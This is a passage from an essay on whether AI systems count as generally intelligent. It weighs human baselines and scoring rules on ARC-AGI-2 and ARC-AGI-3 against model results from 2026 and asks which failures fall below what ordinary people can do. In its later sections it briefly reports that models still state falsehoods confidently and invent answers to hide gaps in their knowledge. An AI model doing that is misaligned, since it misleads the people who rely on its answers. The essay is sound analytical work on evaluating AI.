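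Chilson and Schwitzgebel would question the assumption that generally intelligent machines fail as often as people. If half of those machines couldn't remember the conversation, your estimate would fall only to 34%. Nobody knows the true share, because humans are the only generally intelligent beings that everyone in the debate could study. But someone who excuses a machine's failure because its abilities don't follow the human pattern can't then use that pattern to infer broad ability from a gold medal in mathematics.

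Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* about the *Nature* essay by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks. They think the essay treats high test scores as general intelligence, which they say originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final verdicts often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

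That comparison uses equal conditions, as Buckner demands, so it is better evidence than a list of embarrassing chatbot answers. Reliability in unfamiliar situations should also be compared with human performance. Gick and Holyoak's fortress experiment suggests that most people would fail a standard that required them to reliably transfer what they learn to new problems.

### How the ARC-AGI panels worked

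The ARC-AGI tests are a useful case because their designers paid hundreds of ordinary people to take them. When the second version came out, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the tests, said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. If the tasks really are easy for humans, this standard measures AI against abilities that most people share.

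Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions in a conference room, paying each person $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each task solved. Participants solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. A task advanced only if at least two people solved at least part of it in their first two attempts.

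ARC Prize's launch table gives the average person a score of 60% and the "human panel" a score of 100%, because each task had been solved by at least two people. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, estimates a lower average of 48% to 53% on the 120 tasks used to rank commercial models. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those tasks solved it. The 100% score combines different people's results, and the post's author knew of nobody who had solved all 120 tasks.

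ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about ten members of the public tried each game once, for at most 30 minutes, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. This rule can let through games that most people can't finish. With ten players, a game that only one person in ten can complete has a 26% chance of qualifying.

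ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished the hardest. The private games that determine official scores are harder than the public ones. The completion rates may underestimate what people can do, because players who earn $5 per game in a fixed session have a reason to abandon difficult games. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes.

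The scoring also favours the human side. For each level,

score = (baseline actions ÷ machine's actions)²,

with the ratio capped at 1.15. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level, so those who gave up don't affect it. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between humans at 100% and machines below 1% "basically p-hacking", since the humans score 100% by definition. The accusation is too strong, because the designers published their rules and much of their data. But the contrast does compare single machines with a composite human.

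Even so, the models at first did much worse than ordinary people. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A system that completed every level with five times the baseline number of actions would have scored 4%, so the models were completing almost nothing. Most people fail at least one of these games, but the models failed nearly all of them.

### Current scores

That gap closed within eight months. The model scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the launch scores, which come from the two papers that introduced the tests.

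| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | About 50–60% of tasks | Completed 42% of attempts at the public games |
| Best model soon after launch | 3.0% (May 2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 95.8% | 100% |

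The strongest models are now far better at these tests than the average person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the September results, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score, like GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, depended on software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with only the notes it chooses to write. But the software seems a fair accommodation, because a person playing the game also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

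Practice is a more serious concern. The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 reports that an earlier Gemini model used the number code for colours from the older ARC-AGI tests, though nobody had mentioned the code or the tests to it, so its training had evidently included ARC-AGI material. The human volunteers were mostly seeing this kind of puzzle for the first time, and the machines' ARC-AGI-2 scores relative to theirs may partly reflect this difference in practice.

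High scores on ARC-AGI-2 depend less on computing power than they used to. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a March 2026 survey, noted that the best system in ARC Prize's public competition, which tightly limits computing power, had solved only 24% of the tasks. In results published on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. Faisal reports that all the winning programs are open source and run offline.

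### What the strongest models can and can't do

The best models of late 2026 can do things that almost no person can. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. AI systems have since proved some of the field's most famous conjectures. These results greatly weaken the case Quattrociocchi and his co-authors made against earlier machine proofs, which was that the systems had rapidly searched and recombined known techniques and that some of the problems were obscure rather than hard.

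Models also do long software tasks with little help. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code during a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then checked its predictions against the game. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software development and related work, it scored 57.9%, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

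The clearest weaknesses are in less organized work. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated company that its designers built before choosing the tasks, so the agents had to find the relevant material among unrelated material. They met 68.0% of the grading criteria. When experts instead built a small environment around each task, the agents met 76.7%. The main difference was how often they found the evidence they needed. A test that supplies only the relevant documents can therefore make an agent look more capable than it would be in an office.

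Models also still state falsehoods with confidence. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports scores on an index that measures both how much a model knows and how often it makes things up, from −100 to +100. The highest score was 54, by Gemini 4 Carbon.

ARC Prize doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra as an AGI, partly because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is still working out how to test open-ended innovation.

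### Which failures fall below the common floor

Some of these failures are ones that most people share, and others are not.

| Failure | Can nearly every healthy adult do better? | Below the common floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 4% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks | No, the average person misses about half | No |
| Missing 42% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No, the work takes training | No |
| Not knowing an obscure fact | No | No |
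| Inventing an answer to hide the gap | Usually, though people bluff too | Partly |
| Overlooking documents in a company's files | Depends on the files and the worker's experience | Unclear |
| Misreading an everyday scene | Yes | Yes |
| Storing no new long-term memories | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows rest on older evidence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote in February 2026 that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 the zero for storing long-term memories. Newer systems may do better at both, but finding out requires testing these abilities directly, because a system that can prove a famous conjecture may still be unable to remember a meeting the next day.

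The *WorkWorlds* result is harder to classify. Its tasks include assessing a product's shelf life, which most adults couldn't do. Searching files for a relevant document is a more ordinary skill, but new employees also overlook things in an unfamiliar company. A fair comparison would give new employees the same simulated company, instructions and amount of time.

Falling clearly below the floor on one ability doesn't settle whether a system has general intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests. Most people would say he kept his general intelligence, but a rule that required the ability to form new long-term memories would exclude him. A language model that learned a great deal in training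 but can't store anything new is in a somewhat similar position.

But nobody would have put Molaison in charge of a month-long project. His case suggests that a severe memory failure doesn't settle whether a system is generally intelligent, though it is strong evidence that the system can't replace an employee. The parity argument doesn't weaken that evidence, because the employee can remember what happened last week.

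### What the parity argument allows

The parity argument removes the demand for perfection. A critic can't show that a system lacks general intelligence just by finding a task it fails, any more than she could show this about the surgeon. She also has to show that people can ordinarily do the task with the same time, instructions and tools. This requires results from real people, because guesses about human performance are often too generous. How much the failure counts then depends on how many other activities it affects.

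A defender of the system who replies that "humans make mistakes too" must also show that the mistakes are comparable. The reply works if a model gets a long addition wrong without writing out the steps, because almost anyone would get it wrong in their head. If the model forgets a patient's allergy mentioned a page earlier in the conversation, the defender would have to show that ordinary people often do the same. An unrelated human gap would not excuse the error, just as a doctor who forgot the allergy would not be excused because other doctors can't read music.
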